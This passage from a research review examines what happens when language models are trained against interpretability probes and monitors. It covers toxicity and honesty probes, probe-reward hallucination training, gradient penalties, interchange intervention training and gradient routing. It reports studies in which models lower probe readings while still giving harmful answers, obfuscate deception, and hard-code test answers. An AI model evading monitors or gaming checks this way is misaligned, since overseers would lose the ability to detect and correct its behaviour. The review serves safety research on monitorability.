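| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst on the model whose training had not involved a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking replies by probe score encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is doubtful, because all three models learned only from pairs of texts, and the loss did not reward them for staying readable to the probe. If the source of the rankings matters, it must be because different sources favour different kinds of text.

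In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), researchers at Aether Research report that training against a text-based monitor sometimes weakened a probe they had not used in training. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the change must have come from the text.

However, there is some reason to expect probes to still detect toxicity after any DPO training. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make four models less toxic. The vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before and after training. Toxicity fell through small shifts in activation across all the neurons, and the neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the effect, depending on the model. If DPO changes a model this little, probes should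 usually still work afterwards. This fits the results for the probe-ranked models, but makes the 0.770 harder to explain, since that model also had ordinary DPO training.

### How many toxic replies does each AUC rest on?

The AUC of 0.770 may be partly noise. Wehner and Fritz trained each model with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the percentages in the table correspond to 11, 14 and 15 toxic replies. They don't state how many replies they used for the AUCs. If they used the same 100, the 0.770 comes from comparing 11 toxic replies with 89 others. Moving one toxic reply from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then lower the AUC by 0.09.

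On that assumption, a common approximation gives standard errors of about 0.09 for the 0.770 and 0.05 for the 0.926. The gap between them is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gap between 0.770 and 0.992 is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. These calculations don't include the variation between training runs.

The choice of labels could also have lowered the AUC of 0.770. The same classifier ranked the training pairs, measured toxicity afterwards and labelled the replies for the refit probes. After training, the replies it still labels toxic may be mostly borderline cases, which are hard for any probe to rank. The AUC could then fall even if the model's representation of toxicity had not changed.

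### Results with the gradient penalty

Training a model to imitate toxic comments raised its share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent without the penalty, and to 35 per cent with it. The penalized probe had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe on the model trained without a penalty. Refitting the probe brought its AUC back up to 0.973. When Wehner and Fritz penalized ten probes in turn, those probes had an AUC of 0.958, and refit probes had an AUC of 0.957.

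With 35 toxic replies in 100, the standard error of these AUCs would be about 0.03, so even the small drop may be noise. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies, which would leave their ranking unchanged and require only a new cutoff.

This was also a weak test, because the penalty hardly changed the behaviour. In an appendix, Wehner and Fritz tried penalty weights from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity stayed between 32 and 42 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without a penalty, and did not fall consistently as the weight grew.

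Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested gradient penalties more thoroughly. Using probes that detect harmful text, they trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusal direction. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. When the researchers continued to update the probe during training, this help fell substantially and the models' general ability changed little. Training Qwen3-14B against an updated dishonesty probe raised its score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63.

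This agrees with what Fel and colleagues found when they recomputed the penalized direction in their bird-picture experiment. But the models that Libon and colleagues selected explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. More often, they changed the subject, wrote something useless that looked like an answer, or produced garbled text. The probe penalized harmful text without specifying what a good reply would be.

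Wehner and Fritz also summarize studies that trained models directly to evade activation monitors. In these studies, the behaviour could persist even when some probes stopped detecting it, although some probe designs were more robust.

### Rewarding a model through a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method's success because the company is built on using interpretability to guide training.

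The model first writes a long factual answer. One probe locates individual claims, and another flags those that are probably false. The model must then keep, correct or retract each flagged claim. Two more probes score the corrections and retractions, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as a reward. Prasad and colleagues had trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web.

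The reward probes don't read the activations of the model being trained, called the student. Prasad and colleagues feed the student's text into a frozen copy of the original model and read the activations there. If **h**₀(y) stands for the frozen model's activations on a text y, the reward from the probe is

r(y) = p(**h**₀(y)),

and training estimates the gradient of the average reward as

∇E[r(y)] = E[ r(y)·∇log π(y) ],

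where π(y) is the probability that the student writes y. Suppose the student reorganizes its internals but still gives every text the same probability. The frozen model then reads the same texts as before, and the average reward doesn't change. The student has no direct gain from altering its activations.

The student could still gain reward by writing text that the frozen model misclassifies as a good correction. Prasad and colleagues limited this risk by also checking that each correction was readable and specific, and by penalizing the student for moving too far from a reference model's predictions. The student's activations can also change as a by-product of learning to write differently.

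Blocking the gradient through the probe would not have been enough without the frozen copy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran ten seeds per condition with probes that read the activations of the model being trained. Penalties could shift those activations even though no gradient passed through the probe. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, they saw no such shift, although the model could still misbehave.

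### What makes up the 58 per cent

Prasad and colleagues report a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers questions. The counts below are averages over the three seeds reported in their appendix.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Percentage points of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10 |
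| With corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the claims it corrects or retracts | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the 10 points measure how much less the trained model hallucinates without help. The 35 points arise because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. Much of this effect doesn't require RLFR training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, reports that inserting corrections reduced hallucinations by 24.9 per cent even in the untrained model.

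The last 13 points are a net figure. The probes catch a little over half of the remaining false claims, and the trained model corrects or retracts 3.1 of these per answer. But the probes also flag about 0.9 correct claims per answer, and the trained model maintains none of them, whereas the original model maintained 29 to 44 per cent. This is probably because maintaining a claim earned no reward, so training taught the model to correct or retract any claim the probes flagged.

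### The reward probe still works on the trained model

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes also worked on the student's own activations. For each flagged claim, the student wrote 32 responses. The researchers took the most common type of response, such as a correction, and used the probe for that type to pick the best example.

The probes worked about equally well on both models. When they read the student's activations, the chosen responses resolved 55.3 per cent of the false claims caught, compared with 55.5 per cent when they read the frozen model's. The main text describes this as a result from one seed, but the appendix lists three, and the two figures are close in each.

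Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really compare the two, because running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the direct reward for changing representations. Goodfire also calls the result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization could change it.

The test could also have missed a fair amount of damage to the probes. A single response resolved 52 per cent of the caught claims, and choosing among 32 added only about 3 percentage points, so the overall rate might have fallen only slightly even if the probes had become useless on the student. Correction alone is a more sensitive measure, since choosing among 32 raised it from 16.5 to 23 per cent, though part of that gain may come from the vote. The probes also only had to rank responses, so the test doesn't show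 whether an old cutoff would still be right.

It is also unclear whether the probes kept working because of the reward. The student's next-word predictions differed very little from the original model's, with an average KL divergence of 0.013 to 0.019 per token. The safety directions that Tsatsos measured also hardly rotated under reinforcement learning that involved no probe. The reward probes might therefore have transferred just as well with a reward from another source.

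A good control would be to train the same model for the same number of steps with Gemini's judgments as the reward. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of this training would cost about $344,000 in web searches, compared with $3,800 for computing the probe rewards.

### Why the outcomes might differ

Four features of these experiments could affect whether the old probe keeps working and whether the behaviour changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment penalized SAE latents rather than a probe, but it is a useful comparison because it ran longer.

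| Experiment | Gradient reaches the activations | Rest of the training rewards the behaviour | Length of training | Check updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, ranking | No | No | About 7,000 pairs | No |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Yes | Yes | One pass through 10,000 comments | No |
| Prasad and colleagues | No | No | 360 steps | No |
| Libon and colleagues, frozen probe | Yes | No | 50 steps | No |
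| Libon and colleagues, updated probe | Yes | No | 50 steps | Yes |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Yes | Yes | Several passes through 5,900 examples | No |

Toxicity was easy to reduce in the ranking experiment, because Gemma-3-1B already wrote harmless replies 77 per cent of the time and training only had to make these more common. In the penalty experiment, the two parts of the loss conflicted, because one trained the model to imitate toxic comments and the other used the probe to penalize toxicity.

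But a model may keep a behaviour that is easy to give up. Libon and colleagues' training did not reward harmful answers, yet the models kept giving them when the probe was frozen, because changing the activations was enough to lower the penalty.

The length of training may matter just as much, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty failed only in longer runs. None of the probe experiments shows what would happen in runs that long. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the share of false claims corrected was still rising when training stopped.

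The experiments also differ in model, behaviour and method, so comparing them can't show how much each feature matters. Only Libon and colleagues isolated a single feature, by training the same models once with frozen probes and once with updated ones.

None of these experiments can distinguish relocation from scatter, because none compared the mechanisms of models trained with different seeds. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe on data from three training runs. Its readings were stable when they repeated those runs with the same seeds but shifted when they used new seeds, which hints that seeds matter.

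### What a successful refit shows

A high AUC after refitting the probe shows that a linear probe can still recover the information, but not that the model still uses it in the same way.

Suppose two activations, a and b, both indicate whether a reply is toxic and are equally noisy, but the original model uses only a when it writes. Training then makes it use only b, without changing how either activation responds to text. A probe refit after training still gives a and b equal weight and has the same AUC as before, but ablating a no longer changes the model's replies. The AUC would also stay the same if the model stopped writing toxic replies but could still detect toxicity in text it was given.

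Libon and colleagues' results show how little a refit AUC can reveal about behaviour. These are the AUCs of fresh probes after training against a single linear probe:

| Training | Harmful answers | Fresh probe, Mistral 7B | Fresh probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Against a frozen probe | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Against an updated probe | Much reduced | 0.87 | 0.90 |

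A developer who saw only the last two columns could not tell which training had worked. Libon and colleagues present the high AUCs as evidence that training against probes need not prevent later monitoring, and the AUCs do support that for these models. But each AUC comes from the best-performing layer, so it could stay high even if the signal had moved from one layer to another. The researchers also fitted and tested these probes on text from an existing dataset, so the AUCs mainly show that the models still recognize harm in text they are given.

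The direction of a refit probe isn't a reliable guide to the mechanism either, because probes with very different directions can detect the same property. In Libon and colleagues' experiment, the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. But when Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples from one unchanged model, the average cosine between them was only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. A large turn after refitting may therefore reflect only a different sample of text. Measuring how much probes differ on the model before this training would show how large a turn has to be to exceed the variation between samples.

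Intervening on the finished model is more informative than probing it. When Libon and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale that runs to 1. The same procedure raised the scores of models trained against updated probes by at most 0.07. The Llama model in this group had lost its original refusal direction before training began, so it had to learn another way to avoid harmful answers. A fresh probe could still detect harm in the trained model's activations with an AUC of 0.90, but this did not show that the model no longer depended on the mechanism that ordinary chat models use to refuse.

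## What this means for a target carried to the next model

Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't lie. The developer's target is that when the model asserts a statement, its internal estimate that the statement is false does not rise. This target could distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If a model wrongly tells a user that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, the answer looks the same whether the model is lying or mistaken, but only a lying model internally represents the statement as false.

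In this example, the target works in the developer's first model. The quantity is the estimate of falsity, and the tool is a linear probe at layer 16, which the developer reads just before the statement and again while the model writes it. The cutoff allows a rise of at most 1 unit on 99 of 100 test statements. For causal evidence, the developer showed that steering the model along the probe's direction made it withdraw true statements, and that ablating the direction made it assert more falsehoods.

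The developer then fine-tunes one successor from the same base and pretrains another from scratch. They train both with a penalty for a rise in the reading and a reward for answers that users like, so a lie sometimes earns a higher reward.

### Which part of the target fails

**Removal.** Both successors stop asserting statements that they estimate to be false. The quantity still makes sense in both. In the fine-tuned successor, the old probe may still rank statements well even if the direction has turned by 30 degrees, as Tsatsos's probes did. The old cutoff is less reliable. Adding 3 to every score would not matter, because the target uses the difference between two readings, but doubling the scale of the activations would double the rise. The successor pretrained afresh needs a new probe and a new cutoff. Both successors need new causal evidence, which is awkward to collect when the model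 no longer lies. The developer would have to induce lies, perhaps by steering or by asking the model to play a dishonest character.

A model could also meet the target by no longer representing its false statements as false. The target would then count the model as honest, so the quantity itself would no longer track honesty. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, describes something similar in *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train models to write Python functions, and showed them the test that would grade the code. A length penalty made hard-coding the expected answer the best strategy. During training, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and the share of responses that called hard-coding acceptable rose from 10–40 per cent to 45–65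 per cent. A new probe fitted to this task still detected hard-coding perfectly, so the models apparently still represented the difference, but no longer as deception. This drift occurred without any probe penalty, and adding one did not increase it.

In the **relocation** case, both successors still lie, but their estimate that a statement is false now forms before they start writing it, so it is high throughout and never rises. This would resemble the copying model in which attention moved one token along to satisfy a penalty. The estimate still exists, but the tool reads it at the wrong time, and the old cutoff and causal evidence apply to that reading. The developer can repair the target by also reading the estimate at the end of the prompt. Other models fine-tuned from the same base may be able to share the new probe. A model pretrained from scratch needs its own, but the developer knows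 where to fit it.

Successors can end up with different mechanisms. One computes the estimate early, another moves it to a different direction, and a third encodes it nonlinearly. If a repair works for the first, the developer still learns little about the others.

| Outcome and successor | Quantity | Reading tool | Cutoff | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, same base | Holds | May still work | Needs checking | Needs repeating |
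| Removal, pretrained afresh | Holds | Needs refitting | Needs resetting | Needs repeating |
| Relocation, same base | Holds | Fails, but one replacement may serve all | Reset for the new tool | Old evidence fails; the new mechanism needs a test |
| Relocation, pretrained afresh | Holds | Refit in the newly found place | Needs resetting | Test the new mechanism in each model |
| Scatter, same base | May hold | Needs a new search in each model | Different in each | Different in each |
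| Scatter, pretrained afresh | May hold | Needs a new search in each model | Different in each | Different in each |

With twenty successors, relocation might require one full investigation and nineteen short confirmations, while scatter would require twenty full investigations. The developer needs to investigate at least two or three successors before trusting that the replacement is shared.

Suppose one successor in five lies, and the original check passes 95 per cent of honest models and 10 per cent of lying ones. A successor that passes has a 2.6 per cent chance of lying. If the pressure moves the mechanism so that lying models also pass 95 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 20 per cent, the same as before the test, and stays there until the check is repaired. After relocation, the repaired check can make a pass informative again for every successor, but after scatter, a check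 repaired on one successor may be as useless on the next as the original was.

### Pressure without a probe in the loss

A developer who retrains or drops each candidate that fails the check is also applying training pressure, which builds up from one generation to the next. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares this to natural selection. The check eliminates the bad behaviours it can detect, further training for capabilities produces new ones, and the cycle repeats.

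Suppose each generation has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring a dishonest habit, and the probe detects nine such habits in ten. A model that passes then has a 2.4 per cent chance of having just acquired one that the probe missed. If later models inherit these habits, the chance that the tenth generation has at least one is about 22 per cent. Without selecting models that pass, it would be 89 per cent. But the probe can't detect any of the habits that remain, so passing it again is no evidence that a model lacks them. The calculation assumes that habits don't become harder to detect over time.

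Models in one developer's line may share a hidden mechanism because they inherited it, which would look like relocation. Another developer's line could have inherited a different mechanism, so a developer who studies only their own models could overestimate how widely a repair applies.

A model pretrained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's weights, but its developer may reuse the training recipe and data. Suppose the developer runs the probe over transcripts from the old model, deletes those it flags, and trains the new model on the rest. According to the July review, Taufeeque and colleagues found models whose deceptive text scored low on the probe even when the original model processed it. Some, for example, presented a hard-coded answer as good engineering. By the end of training, such models often scored lower than honest ones. A filter based on this probe would tend to keep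 their text, and the next model could learn the same kind of deception from it.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that developers evaluate an older version of the model, from before any training on interpretability tools, and make it as available as the new version. The tools would give a cleaner reading of the older version, but most people wouldn't use that version. A developer who abandons a model line whenever its older version fails the check is also, once again, selecting models by whether they pass it.

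### Four ways to keep a usable target

**Working out the target again in each model** assumes the least about what successors share, and it can keep all four parts of the target valid. But it requires a new investigation for every release. The developer needs statements that the new model represents as false, and can't just reuse the old labels, because the new model may have learned more. They then have to find the mechanism and repeat the ablations. Only the method of investigation carries over, so the target isn't portable in the sense used here. The method can also miss some mechanisms. If the developer searches only for linear directions and keeps the models in which the search finds nothing wrong, they are selecting for nonlinear mechanisms.

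Developers should keep some checks out of training and selection, because a held-out check can reveal that pressure from training or selection has made the main check unreliable. This means giving up a tool that might have improved the model. If developers respond to a failure by retraining until the model passes, the check is no longer held out.

The held-out check also has to fail in different circumstances from the one used in training. The July review points out that two checks can be correlated because they share blind spots or because training against one degrades the other. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserving more compute-intensive ones for a final test. The reserved tools could include activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.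 Goodfire acknowledges that all these tools may share some assumptions about how networks store information, which would limit their independence.

The developer can keep the first model frozen, feed it the successor's text, and apply the old probe there, as Prasad and colleagues did with their reward probes. The probe and its causal evidence stay valid for the first model, though the cutoff may not suit a new style of text. But the target now depends on whether the *first* model represents a statement as false. If the successor has learned more chemistry, it could lie about a reaction and the probe could miss it.

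This works for either successor, since both write text that the first model can process. Prasad and colleagues note that the readings can come from a different model than the one being trained. They say the probe works directly on their trained model because of its shared starting point, which a successor pretrained from scratch would lack.

The developer could state the honesty target at the level of the algorithm, as a small causal rule in which an estimate of falsity, E, determines whether the model asserts a statement. The developer would test whether a model follows this rule with an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this as running a model on one input (the base) while fixing some internal variables to the values they would have on another input (the source).

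For example, the developer runs the model on "Paris is in France" but inserts the E that the model computed for "Paris is in Italy". If the model follows the rule, it should decline to assert that Paris is in France. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

This preserves the quantity and the design of the causal test, even if E has moved. But the developer still has to find E in every model, as with Frank's refusal gate. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) states that an algorithm is a faithful account of a network only relative to a particular alignment, which maps the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. E may be spread over many neurons, and *Causal Abstraction* allows for this by changing coordinates before the swap and changing them back afterwards. However, the more flexible the search for coordinates, the less a match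 proves, as with the fitted maps Bosco and Srinivasan warned about. The approach also fails if scatter extends to the algorithm itself.

### Training a network to follow a given algorithm

Instead of searching for E in each successor, a developer could decide in advance where it should be. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the swap test into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). They write down an algorithm, assign each of its variables to a set of neurons, and minimize

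Σ Loss( IntInv(C, **b**, **s**, V), IntInv(N, **b**, **s**, Π(V)) ).

A swap sets a variable V in the algorithm C to the value it takes on the source input **s**, and does the same for Π(V), the set of neurons assigned to V in the network N. IntInv is the resulting output for the base input **b**. The loss trains the network to give the same output as the algorithm after the same swap. If it reaches zero, the network is guaranteed to implement the algorithm under that assignment, at least for the inputs covered.

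Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that should output "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The algorithm, however, requires h₁ to stand for p alone and h₂ for q alone. Take p false and q true as the base, so h₂ = 0.5, and insert the h₁ of 0.45 from an input with p true and q false. The algorithm now has two true values and outputs "true", but the network's total is 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network matches the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible swaps. A single IIT update raised this to 32 without changing any of its ordinary answers.

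They also tested the method on images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the right answer. For instance, if it is a 5, the network should report the bottom-left digit. Some combinations appeared only in the test.

| Training method | Accuracy on the test | Swaps that match the algorithm on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
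| Also train probes to read each digit | 0% | 20.5% |
| Also train on images with swapped quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The second row shows how a target based on probes can fail. Training let linear classifiers read each digit from the part of the network assigned to that digit, but it did not make the network use the digits as the algorithm does.

IIT worked here partly because Geiger and colleagues knew a lot about the task. They also swapped activations between different positions in the grid, since all four hold digits. Without these swaps, accuracy on the test was 0.09 per cent. On a navigation task, with IIT alone, the model gave the exact sequence of actions 0.26 per cent of the time when the test required a new direction.

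A third task, judging how two sentences relate, shows that correct behaviour does not guarantee the intended mechanism. Additional training examples gave the language model BERT perfect accuracy, but few swaps matched the intended algorithm. IIT brought both accuracy and the share of matching swaps close to 100 per cent when the assigned neurons were in layer 6 or later.

### Closing the other routes

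IIT never tests components outside the assignment, so a network could pass every swap test while other components also affect its answers. For the honesty target, E might control assertions as intended in the swap tests while an unlisted component produces lies without going through E.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter version of IIT that also swaps the activations of unlisted components and penalizes the network if this makes its answer to the base input wrong. They trained small transformers on simple programs until every swap in the validation data, of both listed and unlisted components, had the intended result. Several unlisted components substantially affected the output in networks trained with plain IIT, but they had little effect in networks trained with the stricter version.

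The guarantee may not extend to inputs unlike those in training, because unlisted components may behave differently on them. When Gupta and colleagues set the activations of these components to zero, the output changed, but researchers widely regard that test as unreliable. Each network was very small and had only one task. The strict networks had very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based tools for finding circuits did poorly on them. A developer who prescribes a mechanism might therefore make other tools for inspecting the model less effective.

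The method can also fail to produce the behaviour at all. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used strict training to build test cases from 30 small programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one more took too long to compile, which left eight usable cases. The aim was to collect working examples, so more tuning might have made some of the others work.

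Strict training would be much harder to apply to honesty in a large language model. Many components legitimately affect what a model asserts, including those that recall facts and choose words, so the developer would need either an algorithm detailed enough to include them or a much narrower definition of the output.

If prescription worked, it would deal with scatter directly, because E would be in a known place in every successor. The developer would repeat a training recipe for each new model instead of searching for E again. But the swap test would then be part of the loss, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

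### Controlling where training stores something

Gradient routing prescribes only a location. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose which parts of a network each piece of training data can update. They replace an activation **a** with

m·**a** + (1 − m)·stop(**a**),

where stop leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. With m = 1, the data train the parts of the network behind that activation as usual. With m = 0, the activation still contributes to the output, but the data can't update those parts through it.

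Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Results hardly varied over 20 runs. The location stayed the same each time, which is encouraging for carrying a target to the next model, although the network was tiny.

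They also trained a 303-million-parameter language model. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed gradients for any of these. They call this *absorption*. Absorption matters for honesty because no developer could label every lie. If training on some labelled lies drew the rest of the mechanism for lying to the same place, the developer could monitor or delete it there.

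Cloud and colleagues removed the subject of forests and trees from a small story-writing model. They added neurons, routed selected tokens from stories on that subject to them, and deleted those neurons after training. When only some of the relevant stories had labels, this worked better than every alternative they tested, including leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. The removal also worked in a model with 700 million parameters.

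Routing need not reward a low reading on a check, so it creates less incentive to evade one. It can still leak, because unlabelled data may teach the unwanted material to other parts of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 follow-up, changes the method to reduce this leakage. It blocks updates to the protected weights directly, because blocking gradients at the activations lets some of the unwanted data update those weights. It also switches off the weights reserved for the unwanted material when training on ordinary data, so the model learns to work without them.

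A developer who routed lies to the same neurons in every successor would know which neurons to check, but would still have to set a new cutoff for each model and test whether it could lie without those neurons. Statements that a model believes to be false are also harder to label than forests or place names.

### Should anyone train on internals?

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's output, because they need the methods that examine how it reached that output to detect misbehaviour, and training on those methods teaches the model to defeat them (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, had argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector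 of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagrees that the subject should be off limits for research. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that some aims may be easier to specify through internals, such as good behaviour that does not depend on the model knowing that someone is watching. All training puts pressure on some imperfect proxy, and Nanda considers it an empirical question whether doing this with internals is worse than doing it with behaviour.

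Nanda also argues that evading a check only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour, not impossible, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. This fits the toy model, but it holds only if the task offers a good alternative to evasion. The July review makes a similar point about two experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest models in all four cases when they combined a strong probe penalty with a strong penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that evaded a probe, so no honest answer could earn the reward. About 30 per cent of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, which means the activations had changed as well as the writing.

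Several replies to Nanda concern which checks would remain if developers trained on a model's internals. One commenter points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals. If training on the internals makes bad readings disappear, the model may have hidden the problem, and the developer has nothing further to check. Nanda answers that there is more than one technique for reading internals, and that nonlinear probes may work where linear ones fail. The same commenter expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes hiding, which would wrongly put the burden of proof on those who suspect a problem.

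There is also disagreement about refitting a probe during training. Nanda expects this to be more effective than using a frozen probe but more dangerous, because it pushes the model toward becoming unreadable to any probe. A commenter on the post objects that if a model has so far responded to this pressure by moving a feature to a new linear direction, it may well keep doing so. In Fel and colleagues' small simulation, frequent refitting pushed a feature into nonlinear form. But fresh probes still worked after Libon and colleagues' 50 steps of training against updated probes, and the July review reports that periodic refitting made little difference to honesty in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments. It is still unclear what would happen in long training runs.

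Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, which it calls intentional design. Suppose the training data include correct mathematics written in pirate slang. Deleting the direction for pirate slang from each update fails, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms can separate the mathematics from the slang, and that training has not bypassed some of its methods so far. It calls the principle "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* doubts that this avoids the problem, and argues that the pressure moves to parts of the model that nobody fully understands.

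Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward versions of the technique in language models, but sees a possible exception. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires learn in different ways, so a reward can depend on what someone believes without directly changing the belief. An AI built like this could have its estimate of falsity in the belief part, where rewards would not directly distort it. Byrnes concedes that the system could still happen upon a lie that doesn't trigger the check, and the reward would then reinforce it. Commenters suggest using gradient routing to create this separation in a language model, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether a competitive model can have parameters for desires alone.

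### Monitoring one model and transferring a target

Most of this dispute concerns whether a developer can still monitor the model they have just trained. For that purpose, it matters little whether the pressure caused relocation or scatter. If ten models each get a fresh probe that detects lies, the developer can monitor all ten, even if the probes read ten unrelated mechanisms.

A target that carries over to the next model requires more than a working monitor in the current one. Nanda expects that a developer who trained against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards. This is good news for monitoring, but it leaves open whether the old probe still works and whether the new one would work in the next model. Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's warnings also concern the loss of a monitor. Even if they are right, every model might evade the check in the same way, so one investigation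 could repair the target for all of them.

Fewer of the claims are about transfer. Prasad and colleagues attribute the survival of their probes to a shared starting point, so their claim covers only successors from that base. The natural-selection argument predicts that a line of models will accumulate whatever the check misses. Neither claim addresses whether separate lines would end up with the same hidden mechanism.

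### Developers' stated positions

In its 2026 essay, Goodfire says that any way of using interpretability in both training and testing would need extensive trials before anyone used it in a frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, went further in a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, saying he would endorse such use only with a strong solution for keeping tests independent. McGrath did not rule out leading AI companies as customers, since Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools or techniques with limited effects on capabilities.

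According to the July review, Goodfire has since announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and used it to reproduce the probe-reward method from its hallucination work. McGrath's condition covers risky cases such as frontier training, so it doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who uses Silico.

In February 2026, Nanda said the wider convention was to accept training on behaviour, frown on training on written reasoning, and mostly ignore internals. Nanda also said that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and that the results did not yet carry much weight.

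A rule against using probes in the training loss would not cover using them to select models or filter data. To judge whether a check is still independent, an outside reviewer would need to know every decision it had influenced, including which earlier models the developer discarded.
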